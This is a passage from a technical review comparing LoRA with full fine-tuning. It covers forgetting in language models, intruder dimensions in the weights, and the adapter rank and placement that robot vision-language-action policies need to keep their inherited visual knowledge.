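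The two studies reach different results mainly because they handled the learning rate differently. Biderman and colleagues used the rate at which each method learned the new task best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared checkpoints across a range of rates. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. Full fine-tuning also gave the better trade-off on Llama-2-7B. They reproduced the older result when they kept only the best rate for learning, so the two findings are compatible. Their Llama-2-7B test used mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning could offer the better trade-off, so it doesn't challenge the earlier programming result at that scale.

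Other recent comparisons point in both directions:

- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B at nearly equal learning. On medical questions, full fine-tuning forgot 46.5% of what the model had known and LoRA 50.4%. On a general knowledge test, the figures were 21.4% and 20.1%.
- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found comparable forgetting with both methods. It suggests that translation required only a small change from models that could already translate, whereas code and mathematics require a larger one.
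- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, another small language model, on several tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower, 59.5% against 64.5%.
- *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still lost substantial performance on the original domain. A penalty on changes to the weights that mattered most there recovered about 4 percentage points.

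LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning at the settings developers normally use, but lowering the learning rate in full fine-tuning can reduce forgetting as much or more. All these experiments used language models without robot actions, so they can't establish how much a VLA would retain.

### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked at what LoRA does to the finished matrix W₀ + ΔW. After full fine-tuning, its leading singular vectors closely matched those of W₀. After LoRA, some of them resembled none of the old ones. They call these new vectors intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the new matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector xᵢ of the old one stays below a threshold ε:

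maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

An intruder can lie within the space that the old vectors span. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 old directions has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Intruders appeared in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2,048. To test whether they cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, this reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking old singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that the intruders themselves cause forgetting.

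They can also build up. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. This conflicts with the BERT result, so whether LoRA has an advantage in sequential training seems to depend on the tasks and the procedure.

Xie and Alanwar worked out how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. They calculate a threshold θ for each matrix from its pretrained singular values alone. If σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, an intruder should appear when

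(α/r)σ₁(BA) > θ

Across 9,840 scans of individual matrices, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two in 82% of cases. Guessing each adapter's median threshold did as well, but that requires running the scans first. The formula is more useful for finding the layers at risk before training.

Their interventions show that an update's location and direction both matter. In Mistral-7B, applying an update only to matrices above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while an update of the same total norm in the other matrices raised it only to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the first kind of update did only about 1.5 times as much damage as the second. In a separate test with artificial updates of equal norm, an update concentrated in one random direction created intruders in every matrix, while one aligned with the strongest old directions never did.

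These results explain how a tighter limit on rank can sometimes do harm. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B spread the change over roughly 385 and 345 directions respectively, leaving even the strongest direction 100 to 200 times below the threshold. LoRA has to fit a comparable change into at most r directions, which makes each one stronger. Lowering the learning rate helped without changing the rank. For a rank-256 adapter on Mistral, halving the learning rate reduced the share of matrices above the threshold from 91% to 27%. Perplexity rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall.

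The newer comparison by Li and colleagues partly supports this account. For all six methods, undoing the changes to the strongest singular directions reduced forgetting more than undoing changes elsewhere. But in Llama, the same edit lowered LoRA's accuracy on the new task by about 27 percentage points. Changes to these directions can therefore both cause forgetting and support the new skill, so it may not always be possible to reverse the forgetting without losing some of the skill.

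### What "LoRA fine-tuning" means in robotics

LoRA fine-tuning can put adapters throughout a robot policy's backbone or leave the backbone without any. The OpenVLA-OFT recipe does the first, and the default settings in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, do the second.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces the OpenVLA-OFT recipe, which trains 279 million parameters for LIBERO. LoRA's rank limit applies only to the 111 million in the rank-32 adapters. The rest are in a new action head (151 million) and a new network that reads the robot's joint and gripper positions (17 million).

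Some of the adapters must be outside the language model, because rank-32 adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers would account for only about 80 million of the adapter parameters. Adapters throughout the vision encoder and projector would account for nearly all of the other 31 million.

The OpenVLA-OFT recipe changes the backbone's computation in ways that a parameter count doesn't measure. In OpenVLA's language model, each token can use information only from earlier tokens. OpenVLA-OFT removes this restriction so that it can predict all the actions at once, which can change the activations even where every weight stays the same. It also puts the new action head in place of the layer that turns the final activations into words. For a real two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues add modules that use the instruction to rescale and shift the activations in every block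 of the vision encoder.

OpenVLA had already been trained on about a million robot demonstrations before this recipe began, so the adapters limit the rank of the change from OpenVLA. They cannot bring back anything the original VLM lost during that training.

LeRobot's defaults are much narrower. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning with 🤗 PEFT*, adapters for SmolVLA, a small open VLA, go on the action expert's query and value matrices. They also go on the matrices that bring in the robot's state and carry actions into and out of the expert, but not on the VLM's own layers.

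| | OpenVLA-OFT for LIBERO | LeRobot defaults for SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | OpenVLA, already a robot policy | SmolVLA, already a robot policy |
| Language model | Rank-32 adapters | Frozen |
| Vision encoder | Adapters, judging by the parameter count | Frozen |
| Action output | New head, trained in full | Adapters on the existing expert and projections |
| Rank | 32 | 64 in the documented example |

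With LeRobot's defaults, the VLM's weights cannot drift, despite the higher rank in the example. A developer can change this with two settings, one that moves the adapters to other matrices and one that names layers to train in full. A run that trained the whole vision encoder and put adapters everywhere else would still count as LoRA fine-tuning.

The learning rate deserves as much attention as the choice of which matrices to adapt. Hugging Face advises that LoRA can usually use a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, and its example uses 0.001. Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA learned best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. For adapters inside the backbone, following this advice could remove much of the expected protection against forgetting, since higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting in RoBERTa.

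Robot experiments rarely isolate the effect of LoRA. Kim and colleagues' LoRA-based policy outperformed a fully fine-tuned π0 on a two-armed robot, but the two policies differ in their backbones, pretraining data and the way they generate actions, so the result does not show that LoRA was the better way to fine-tune.

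## How high a rank does robot control need?

Rank 32 is a common default for LoRA in robotics. Two studies on real robot arms fine-tuned the same policy, π0, at ranks from 8 upwards and got different results. In the first, rank 32 did about as well as full fine-tuning. In the second, π0 needed a rank near 128, and even that was not enough when a single policy had to learn four tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from the vision encoder, which the first study trained in full at every rank.

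### Where the default came from

In 2024, OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned an early version of their model for tabletop tasks on a Franka arm and tested each resulting policy in 33 trials. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 69.7% of trials, and LoRA succeeded in 68.2% at both rank 32 and rank 64. The rank-32 adapters covered every linear layer, including those in the vision encoder, but had only 1.4% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. LoRA also cut the computation about eightfold. They concluded that the rank made almost no difference and recommended 32.

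With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods extends about 20 percentage points either way. A test of two neighbouring ranks also can't show what would happen at rank 8 or 256.

### Six ranks on an assembly robot

Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning*, ran a much fuller test. They fine-tuned π0 for a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, on four assembly tasks:

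- inserting a bolt into a round hole
- inserting a bolt into a hexagonal recess, which also requires the right orientation
- finding the correct bolt on a tray and dropping it into a bin
- pressing a bearing into a tight housing.

The researchers recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, about 5.5 hours in total, and tested every policy 20 times per task. The score is the average share of sub-goals completed, so a policy that grasps the bolt but fails to insert it gets partial credit. π0 scored zero before fine-tuning.

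| What they trained | Task progress | Trainable parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.76 | 3,238 |
| Rank 8, plus the whole vision encoder | 0.65 | 438 |
| Rank 16, plus the whole vision encoder | 0.66 | 457 |
| Rank 32, plus the whole vision encoder | 0.74 | 496 |
| Rank 64, plus the whole vision encoder | 0.71 | 574 |
| Rank 128, plus the whole vision encoder | 0.72 | 729 |
| Rank 256, plus the whole vision encoder | 0.68 | 1,041 |
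| Rank 16 in the language model and 128 in the action expert, plus the whole vision encoder | 0.69 | 534 |
| Rank 128 in the language model and 16 in the action expert, plus the whole vision encoder | 0.69 | 652 |
| Rank 32 everywhere, including the vision encoder | 0.43 | 91 |
| Rank 32, with the vision encoder frozen | 0.14 | 81 |
| The action expert only, with the whole VLM frozen | 0.15 | 315 |

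None of the policies with a fully trained vision encoder differed significantly from full fine-tuning, but the scores are too imprecise to show that they performed equally well. Each score has a margin of error of 0.07 or 0.08, so the measured gap of 0.02 between full fine-tuning and rank 32 could reflect a true gap of anything from about 0.13 in favor of full fine-tuning to 0.09 in favor of LoRA. Ferchau and colleagues describe performance as rising up to rank 32 and then levelling off, but the differences between ranks are also within the noise, and a flat line fits the data almost as well.

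Freezing the vision encoder at rank 32 removed 415 million trainable parameters. The encoder therefore held about 95% of the 438 million parameters trained in the rank-8 run, and it had no rank limit. The sweep supports the claim that a low rank is enough for the language model and the action expert if the vision encoder trains in full. When the vision encoder had only rank-32 adapters, progress fell from 0.74 to 0.43, a drop far too large to be chance.

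Freezing the VLM hurts some models much more than others, so the score of 0.15 may not carry over to other models. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) found that freezing it lowered the LIBERO scores of π0 and its successor π0.5 by 23 to 56 percentage points, but lowered those of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 by at most 6. NVIDIA had kept the VLM largely frozen when pretraining the GR00T models, whereas the π models' action experts had been trained together with the VLM.

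For a factory, the practical advantage of rank 32 is lower memory use. It reduced the space needed for weights and optimizer data from 36.2 to 10.8 gibibytes, so training fitted on a consumer graphics card and the company's recordings could stay on site.

### The puzzle of the missing energy

Ferchau and colleagues then decomposed the weight change that full fine-tuning had produced in each feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately). They calculated how much of the change's spectral energy was in its strongest directions.

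| Feed-forward layers in | Energy in the top 32 directions | Directions needed for 95% of the energy | Share of all available directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | about 37% | 1,402 | about 47% |
| Action expert | about 57% | 441 | about 31% |
| Vision encoder | not given | 597 | about 52% |

The rank-32 policy did about as well as the fully fine-tuned one, even though no rank-32 approximation of the language model's update would be close. The best one would have a relative error of √(1 − 0.37), or about 0.79, by the error formula given earlier.

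Ferchau and colleagues suggest that the tasks require change in a small number of directions and that the rest of the change may be noise. Some of the rest could well be noise. Every training batch has its own quirks, and thousands of small adjustments to them would add up to a change spread thinly over many directions.

But equal performance doesn't establish this, because LoRA finds its own update from the same pretrained weights rather than compressing the one that full fine-tuning finds. If many different weight changes can produce a working policy, full fine-tuning may have found one that really does use hundreds of directions, while LoRA found one that uses 32. The other 63% of the energy would then be avoidable, but deleting it from the fully fine-tuned policy could still break that policy. The vision encoder also trained freely in both runs, so it could have made up for whatever the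 language model's adapters couldn't learn.

A direct test would need no more training. It would start from the fully fine-tuned policy, leave the vision encoder as it is, reduce the update in each of the other weight matrices to its k strongest directions, and repeat the robot trials with k at 32, 128 and 512. If progress stays near 0.76 at 32, the discarded directions were not needed for these tasks. A second test would remove the 32 strongest directions and keep the rest. If that policy still does better than one with no update in those matrices, the weak directions contain something useful. Fine-tuning again with the data in a different order would also help, because directions the task requires should tend to recur, while those produced by noise should change.

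### One layer that stands out

The number of directions needed to reach 95% of the energy varied a lot from layer to layer. It was highest in the last feed-forward layer of the language model, where one group of weights needed about 3,500 of its 4,096. In the action expert, the last layers needed fewer directions than the ones before them.

The VLM's last layer had learned to predict words, and Ferchau and colleagues think the spike arose because that layer needed an unusually complex change to become useful for a new robot.

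π0's architecture suggests a duller explanation. The action expert takes in only the keys and values from the backbone's attention layers, and the model computes the last of these *before* the last feed-forward layer. The output of that feed-forward layer leads only to word prediction, which the action loss ignores. The layer should therefore receive no gradient at all. Whatever change it shows would come from rounding or from weight decay, a slight shrinking that the optimizer applies to all weights, and both of those spread over nearly every direction.

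If this is right, the change in that layer is tiny, and we can't learn anything about robot control from its spectrum. The Frobenius norm of the layer's update would settle the question because it measures the size of the change, which an energy share does not.

### A new arm and a much steeper curve

Kim and colleagues, whose measure of cumulative energy appeared earlier, fine-tuned π0 and SmolVLA for the AgileX PiPER, an arm with seven degrees of freedom that was not in π0's pretraining data. They collected 120 demonstrations of each of four tasks: opening a pot, pouring a block into a basket, pressing a button and putting a grape in a basket. They trained one set of policies on single tasks and another on all four together.

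Averaging their results over the four tasks gives these success rates:

| Rank | π0, separate policies | π0, one policy for all | SmolVLA, separate policies | SmolVLA, one policy for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 16 | 23.3% | 21.7% | 63.3% | 25.0% |
| 32 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 81.7% | 31.7% |
| 64 | 78.3% | 48.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 60.0% |
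| Full fine-tuning | 86.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 86.7% |

The scores for individual tasks are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 trials per task, so differences of 10 points between these averages mean little. But the overall pattern is far too strong to be noise. At rank 32, π0 succeeded about half as often as it did after full fine-tuning. It needed rank 128 to match full fine-tuning on single tasks, and no rank tested matched it when one policy was trained on all four tasks.

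Kim and colleagues contrast this with LLaMA-7B, a language model that comes close to full fine-tuning at rank 4 or 8. They argue that robot control needs a higher rank and that an unfamiliar arm raises the required rank further. To support the second claim, they compared the spectra of π0 after training on PiPER data and after training on DROID, which was recorded with a Franka arm already familiar to π0. Reaching 99% of the energy took more directions with PiPER in every part of the model. But the two datasets differ in more than the arm, and Ferchau and colleagues' results show that a policy may need far fewer directions than its spectrum suggests.

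The rank needed for a new arm depends on the model as well as the arm. With separate policies on the same tasks and arm, SmolVLA reached 81.7% at rank 32, while π0 reached only 41.7%.

### LoRA-SP, which chooses the rank for each input

Because the best rank varied so much, Kim and colleagues designed a method that sets it automatically. LoRA-SP (for "select" and "prune") works as follows:

1. Each adapted weight matrix gets a matrix U with 128 columns and a matrix V with 128 rows. Together they supply 128 candidate directions.
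2. A small two-layer network, the router, takes the layer's input x and outputs a score for each direction. No score is negative.
3. The scores s(x) play the part of singular values, so the update is ΔW(x) = U diag(s(x)) V. It is different for every input.
4. The method squares the scores and keeps the smallest set of directions whose share of the total reaches a target η, normally 0.9. It sets the other scores to zero. With scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1, it would keep the first two.
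5. During training, an extra loss of 1 − E(k), multiplied by 0.01, pushes the router to concentrate its scores on the directions it has kept.

Kim and colleagues treat η as a guarantee on the approximation error, but strictly it is only a tuning parameter. The guarantee would hold in a true singular value decomposition, where the directions are orthogonal, but nothing in the training losses they describe forces this on U and V.

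When one SmolVLA policy handled all four tasks, LoRA-SP succeeded in 91.7% of trials, using 60 directions on average. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 86.7% and plain LoRA at rank 128 in 60.0%. With π0, LoRA-SP used 76 directions and matched full fine-tuning at 83.3%. LoRA-SP's 83.3% is uncertain because Kim and colleagues give its score for opening the pot as 80.0% in one table and 60.0% in another. The lower score would reduce its average to 78.3%, still well above plain LoRA. On single tasks, however, LoRA-SP with π0 reached only 78.3%, against 93.3% for plain LoRA at rank 128.

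LoRA-SP's advantage with several tasks doesn't seem to come from using fewer directions. Raising η from 0.9 to 0.99 with SmolVLA increased the number in use from 60 to 114, but average success stayed at 91.7%. Plain LoRA used a similar number, 128, and did far worse. Unlike plain LoRA, LoRA-SP can weight those directions differently for each input. The concentration loss also matters, since success fell to 78.3% without it.

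Other results support this. Kim and colleagues also tested a method that blends several adapters according to the input, which averaged 70.0% with π0 and 76.7% with SmolVLA. Both averages were better than plain LoRA's, though the method did not win on every task. In *VLA-GSE*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined an adapter that is always active with several that a router switches on for particular inputs. When all the adapters were always active, success on a set of long simulated tasks fell from 74.1% to 63.1%. *PhaseLoRA* (2026) gives a plausible reason, which is that plain LoRA applies the same correction throughout a task, even though the robot moves quickly towards an object, makes contact and then aligns it precisely.

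So when plain LoRA needs a high rank, this may partly reflect the demand that one fixed update serve many different situations.

### Why do the two sweeps disagree?

The treatment of the vision encoder explains the most about the difference between the two studies. Kim and colleagues' rank-8 run trained only 0.6% of π0's parameters, too few to include a fully trained vision encoder. Their results should therefore be compared with Ferchau and colleagues' policy that used rank 32 everywhere, including the vision encoder. That policy scored 0.43, or 57% of what full fine-tuning achieved in the same study. Kim and colleagues' rank-32 policies reached 48% to 50% of their own full fine-tuning result. The two studies score trials differently, but their results are similar when the set-ups are comparable.

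Both studies also found signs that the vision encoder needs the most capacity. In Ferchau and colleagues' spectra, its update was the most spread out relative to matrix size. LoRA-SP, which sets the number of directions automatically, used 84 per input in SmolVLA's vision encoder and about 35 in each of the other two parts.

OpenVLA is the exception, because it matched full fine-tuning with rank-32 adapters in the vision encoder. Even with only 33 trials, a loss of half its performance would have been obvious.

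The choice of arm may account for that exception, and for some of the gap between the sweeps. Kim and colleagues list both the Franka and the UR5e among the robots that typically appear in pretraining data, while the PiPER was new to π0. Ferchau and colleagues describe a gap between the UR5e and the pretraining data, and π0 initially scored zero, so something was unfamiliar, but that could have been the cameras or the tasks. Nobody has yet changed the arm while treating the vision encoder the same way. Repeating the PiPER sweep with a fully trained vision encoder would separate the two explanations.

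Multi-task training can't be the main reason. Ferchau and colleagues appear to have trained each policy on all four tasks together, since they normalized the data over all 800 demonstrations, and rank 32 still did well. With π0 on the PiPER, rank 32 averaged 41.7% whether the policy learned one task or four. Multi-task training matters at higher ranks, where it makes the difference between 93.3% and 60.0%.

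The learning rate is harder to rule out, because an adapter that learns too slowly looks just like one whose rank is too low. Ferchau and colleagues used the same peak learning rate throughout, without the roughly tenfold increase that often suits LoRA, and Kim and colleagues report identical conditions for all their methods, so both may have underestimated low ranks. Jiang and colleagues tuned each method separately, and plain LoRA still succeeded in fewer trials than full fine-tuning (69.2% against 74.9%) on LIBERO-Plus, which alters LIBERO's scenes and instructions.

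The same experiment shows how much an adapter's design can matter with a fixed number of parameters. The variant rsLoRA, which divides the adapter's update by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself, reached 73.1%. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 75.3%.

Ferchau and colleagues set α equal to r, which kept the LoRA scaling factor α/r at 1 for every rank. They worry that the usual scaling slowed learning at high ranks and hid a benefit above rank 32, but that happens when α stays fixed and α/r shrinks as the rank grows. If scaling did hurt their high-rank runs, overly large steps are the more likely cause, because the first LoRA update contains the term AᵀA, which grows as A gains rows.

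Scoring could also hide some of the performance lost at a low rank. A policy that completes three of four sub-goals in every trial earns 0.75 for task progress, but its success rate is zero. Low-rank policies that reach the hole and then fail to insert the bolt would score much higher under Ferchau and colleagues' system than under Kim and colleagues'.

### Where the adapters go

In simulation, the location of the adapters can matter more than their rank. *VLAFlow* (2026) tested this on LIBERO with a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B. With adapters in the action expert alone, success rose from 63.2% at rank 64 to 78.6% at rank 512. Adapters of rank 128 in both the VLM and the action expert reached 95.7%, despite having fewer parameters in total (73 million against 104 million). Full fine-tuning reached 97.5%. The policy needed some change in the VLM rather than a very high rank, which the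 results from the action expert alone would not have shown.

### Can LoRA beat full fine-tuning?

Plain LoRA has sometimes beaten full fine-tuning on robot tasks, but only narrowly. In *VLAFlow*, rank-256 adapters on both sides scored 97.8%, 0.3 points above full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues' single-task π0 policies scored 6.7 points higher with rank-128 adapters than with full fine-tuning, or about four more successes in 60 trials. The larger gains come from more elaborate designs, such as the routed adapters in *VLA-GSE*, which reached 81.2% on LIBERO-Plus.

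Full fine-tuning can also beat LoRA by a much larger margin. *HuGe* (2026) tested both on three versions of a humanoid robot policy that had no earlier robot training. Full fine-tuning averaged between 55% and 60%, which was 19 to 39 points better than LoRA. Starting from a plain VLM probably makes the task harder for LoRA, because the adapters have to learn robot control from scratch. Ferchau and colleagues, by contrast, started from a policy that could already control several robots. But Jiang and colleagues also started from a plain VLM and found a gap of only 4 points on a real PiPER arm (61.7% against 65.8%), so the starting point can't be the whole explanation.

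Which fine-tuning recipe works best can also change if fine-tuning is only the first stage. In *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 to a simulated multi-fingered hand that was new to it. One of their recipes, which closely followed Ferchau and colleagues', used LoRA at rank 32 in the language model and action expert and fully trained the vision encoder. They then froze each policy and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses the noise from which the action expert starts. The LoRA recipe improved least reliably. A higher rank probably wouldn't have fixed this, because full fine-tuning also did badly, while training only the action expert led to success in 95–100% of trials at the positions used for practice.

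## Does training few parameters mean changing little of what the model does?

Training few parameters can still change much of what a model does. LoRA often trains only a few per cent of a model's parameters, but even a rank-one update can reverse a direction that later layers depend on. Experiments on robot policies have found both small and large changes in behaviour. One policy trained only through low-rank adapters still answers most questions about images nearly as well as the VLM it was built from, while another lost some visual detail under LoRA. A third policy's success rate rose from half its trials to 87% after its developers trained just 4,096 parameters.

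### A robot policy that still answers questions

The main evidence that LoRA can protect a VLM's knowledge comes from VLM2VLA, the policy that *Actions as Language* introduces. Its developers started from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter VLM from Google. They trained rank-16 adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices for one pass through Bridge, a dataset of demonstrations on a WidowX arm in toy kitchens.

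They also rewrote the demonstrations as text, using Gemini, a larger Google model, to split each one into steps at a total cost of about $900. For each step, VLM2VLA learns to write a subtask such as "Grasp Lid Handle", then a rough motion plan, then a list of numbers for movement along three axes and the gripper's state. The policy can't rotate its gripper because the text format leaves out rotation.

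The developers expected LoRA to preserve knowledge only if the new task resembled what the model could already do. Before fine-tuning, Gemma gave actions written as text a much higher probability than actions coded as rarely used tokens, the method OpenVLA uses. To test this expectation, the developers trained a second version, VLM2VLA-AT, on the same data with the same settings, except that Gemma's ten least likely tokens replaced the digits 0 to 9.

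They tested both versions on 12 VQA benchmarks. Six of them are shown here, with an average over the 11 that use a percentage scale:

| Benchmark | Gemma-3-12B | VLM2VLA | VLM2VLA-AT | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| MMBench, English | 76.9 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 0 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 74.7 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 55.7 | 43.0 |
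| TextVQA (text in photos) | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 42.5 | 0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 | 16.7 | 0 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 63.9 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 37.2 | 6.3 |

VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on every benchmark and beat Gemma on three. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve.

The version with rare tokens did about as well as the version with ordinary digits, which is evidence against the developers' original reasoning. They accept that LoRA is mainly responsible for the retention, however the digits are coded.

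OpenVLA's scores of zero should be interpreted with the same caution as the Qwen model's 0.04% on POPE. OpenVLA scored 0 on MMBench in English but 43.0 on the Chinese version, a translation of the same test. A model that had lost the visual knowledge needed for the test would fail in both languages. The zeros are probably due at least partly to answers that the grading software could not use.

### What the comparison with OpenVLA leaves open

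VLM2VLA and OpenVLA differ in much more than LoRA. VLM2VLA has 12 billion parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion, and started from a stronger VLM. It made one pass through one dataset, while OpenVLA made 27 passes through a far larger mixture. The September 2025 version of the VLM2VLA paper doesn't include a Gemma model fully fine-tuned on the same text, so it can't show how much of the retention is due to LoRA.

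The training targets differ too. Even VLM2VLA-AT writes its subtasks and motion plans in plain English, and both versions were also trained to answer simple questions about which way the robot should move, so Gemma kept producing ordinary language throughout training. OpenVLA's loss is computed only on action tokens.

ECoT, the OpenVLA variant that writes out its reasoning before it acts, comes closest to the missing comparison. It was also trained only on Bridge, with a lot of text in its targets, but without LoRA. It scored below 5 on nine of the eleven percentage-scale benchmarks and zero on MME, so text in the training targets is not enough to prevent the collapse. However, this is not a controlled test, because ECoT has the same older backbone as OpenVLA and encodes its actions differently from either version of VLM2VLA.

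Outside robotics, *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) does compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same model and task. The model had to decide which steps, such as a web search, were needed to answer a question about an image. It learned this about equally well with either method. Afterwards, the LoRA version could still answer ordinary VQA questions itself, but the fully fine-tuned version no longer responded to them properly. The paper suggests that full fine-tuning had tied the model too closely to the planning format. This again looks more like a lost ability to answer than lost knowledge, and it supports the view that LoRA can protect that ability when everything else is equal.

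### Knowledge that the robot does not use

The two versions of VLM2VLA score almost the same on VQA but perform very differently on the robot. In one task, the arm had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from the Pokémon cartoons. He does not appear in the Bridge data, so the policy has to recognize him from what Gemma learned on the web. The version with ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, and the version with rare tokens in 30%.

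Judging by its VQA scores, VLM2VLA-AT kept Gemma's general knowledge about as well as VLM2VLA did, but it used that knowledge less. A high VQA score after robot training therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will act on the model's general knowledge.

The written plans give a hint of where the connection fails. In another task, the developers told the policies in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi to pick up a carrot, and checked whether each policy's plan named the right object. VLM2VLA-AT struggled with this as well, while VLM2VLA sometimes wrote "gajar", the Hindi word for carrot, in its English plan. Both versions write their plans in ordinary words and use the rare tokens only in the list of movements at the end, so some of VLM2VLA-AT's failure occurs before it produces any action.

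The size of the gap is uncertain, because with 30 trials per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 54 percentage points. The target was always either a carrot or an eggplant, so if both were on the table, a policy that grasped perfectly but chose at random would succeed half the time. VLM2VLA also did better than VLM2VLA-AT on every other task, including those that needed no world knowledge, so part of its lead may come from better motor control.

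OpenVLA did best on the two simplest tasks, picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate, probably because it had been trained on far more demonstrations. VLM2VLA's text format also made it slow. It took a median of 6.1 seconds to plan and write each set of movements, and it relied on Gemini to check whether each subtask was complete.

### Emojis as a test of inherited knowledge

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, designed a task that scores motor skill and inherited knowledge separately. A simulated arm must pick up a cube and place it on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction describes. Emojis are common on the web, but fewer than 5% of those in the test correspond to anything named in the robot data's instructions.

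The demonstrations for fine-tuning, 500 in all, use 100 emojis, and the main test uses 100 others. Success splits into two factors:

overall success = execution × recognition

Execution is the share of trials in which the cube ends up on any card. Recognition is the share of those trials in which the card is the right one, so guessing gives 33%.

Zhang and colleagues built a policy like π0 on PaliGemma, trained all its weights on 913,000 robot demonstrations, and then fully fine-tuned it on the emoji task. Over five test runs, it averaged 93.6% on execution but only 45.2% on recognition of new emojis. PaliGemma itself was right 89% of the time when given a similar choice among three options.

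Correcting for guesses makes the loss clearer. If a policy knows a share p of the emojis and guesses at the rest, its recognition rate r is

r = p + (1 − p)/3

At 45.2%, p is about 18%. For PaliGemma's 89%, it is about 84%.

They then repeated the last stage twice, first with LoRA and then with only the action expert trainable. Both raised recognition slightly. Training only the action expert also made the policy worse at the emoji combinations in its own training data, though it still placed the cube reliably. The backbone was frozen in that run, yet recognition was still not close to PaliGemma's, which suggests that most of the loss happened before the final fine-tuning.

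The damage to recognition had occurred earlier, when all the weights were trained on the large robot dataset. Recognition exceeded 90% when Zhang and colleagues skipped that dataset and applied LoRA directly to PaliGemma, and also when they used LoRA in both stages. They describe both approaches as freezing the VLM, although the adapters still change what it computes. But these policies needed 20,000 training steps to learn to pick up a cube and put it down, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the policy whose weights had all been trained on robot data.

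A test on a real arm, in which the robot only had to touch the right card, gave similar results. The standard policy chose correctly in 11 of 30 trials, where guessing would average 10. A policy that started from the plain VLM chose correctly in 20 of the 28 trials in which it touched a card.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to protect the knowledge by co-training. Training the model to name emojis shown as plain symbols did not improve recognition. Training it to name emojis printed on cards in the robot's own scene did, and this policy chose correctly in 26 of 30 trials on the real arm. Training on plain symbols presumably preserved the emoji names in the model, but the robot benefited only when training linked those names to the scenes in which it had to act. The two versions of VLM2VLA showed the same difference between keeping knowledge and using it.

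### Visual detail that LoRA did not protect

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, found that a policy can lose visual knowledge even when it is fine-tuned only with LoRA. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated pick-and-place demonstrations, with rank-32 adapters on all its linear layers.

The paper measured the effect on vision by training linear probes to sort ordinary photographs into 100 categories. The probe was right 79.9% of the time with the original OpenVLA and 77.5% after LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA had not kept the representations intact, though the loss is small and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

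The paper's other results don't isolate the effect of LoRA, though they look more dramatic. On a test of everyday symbols, Prismatic, the VLM behind OpenVLA, found the right public information sign 62% of the time, while OpenVLA found it 24% of the time. Scores for weather icons fell from 62% to 32%, and those for colours stayed at 69%. These drops include the effects of OpenVLA's original training, in which its developers trained all its weights on about a million demonstrations. The same applies to a chart in which Prismatic's activations for cups, bottles and knives form separate clusters and OpenVLA's overlap. The paper also compares which parts of an image OpenVLA and Qwen2.5-VL attend to, but OpenVLA isn't built on Qwen2.5-VL.

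Colour is an exception, and robot instructions often mention it. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that training erodes knowledge of things absent from the robot data, such as traffic signs, but not knowledge the robot still needs.

### Same adapters, different loss

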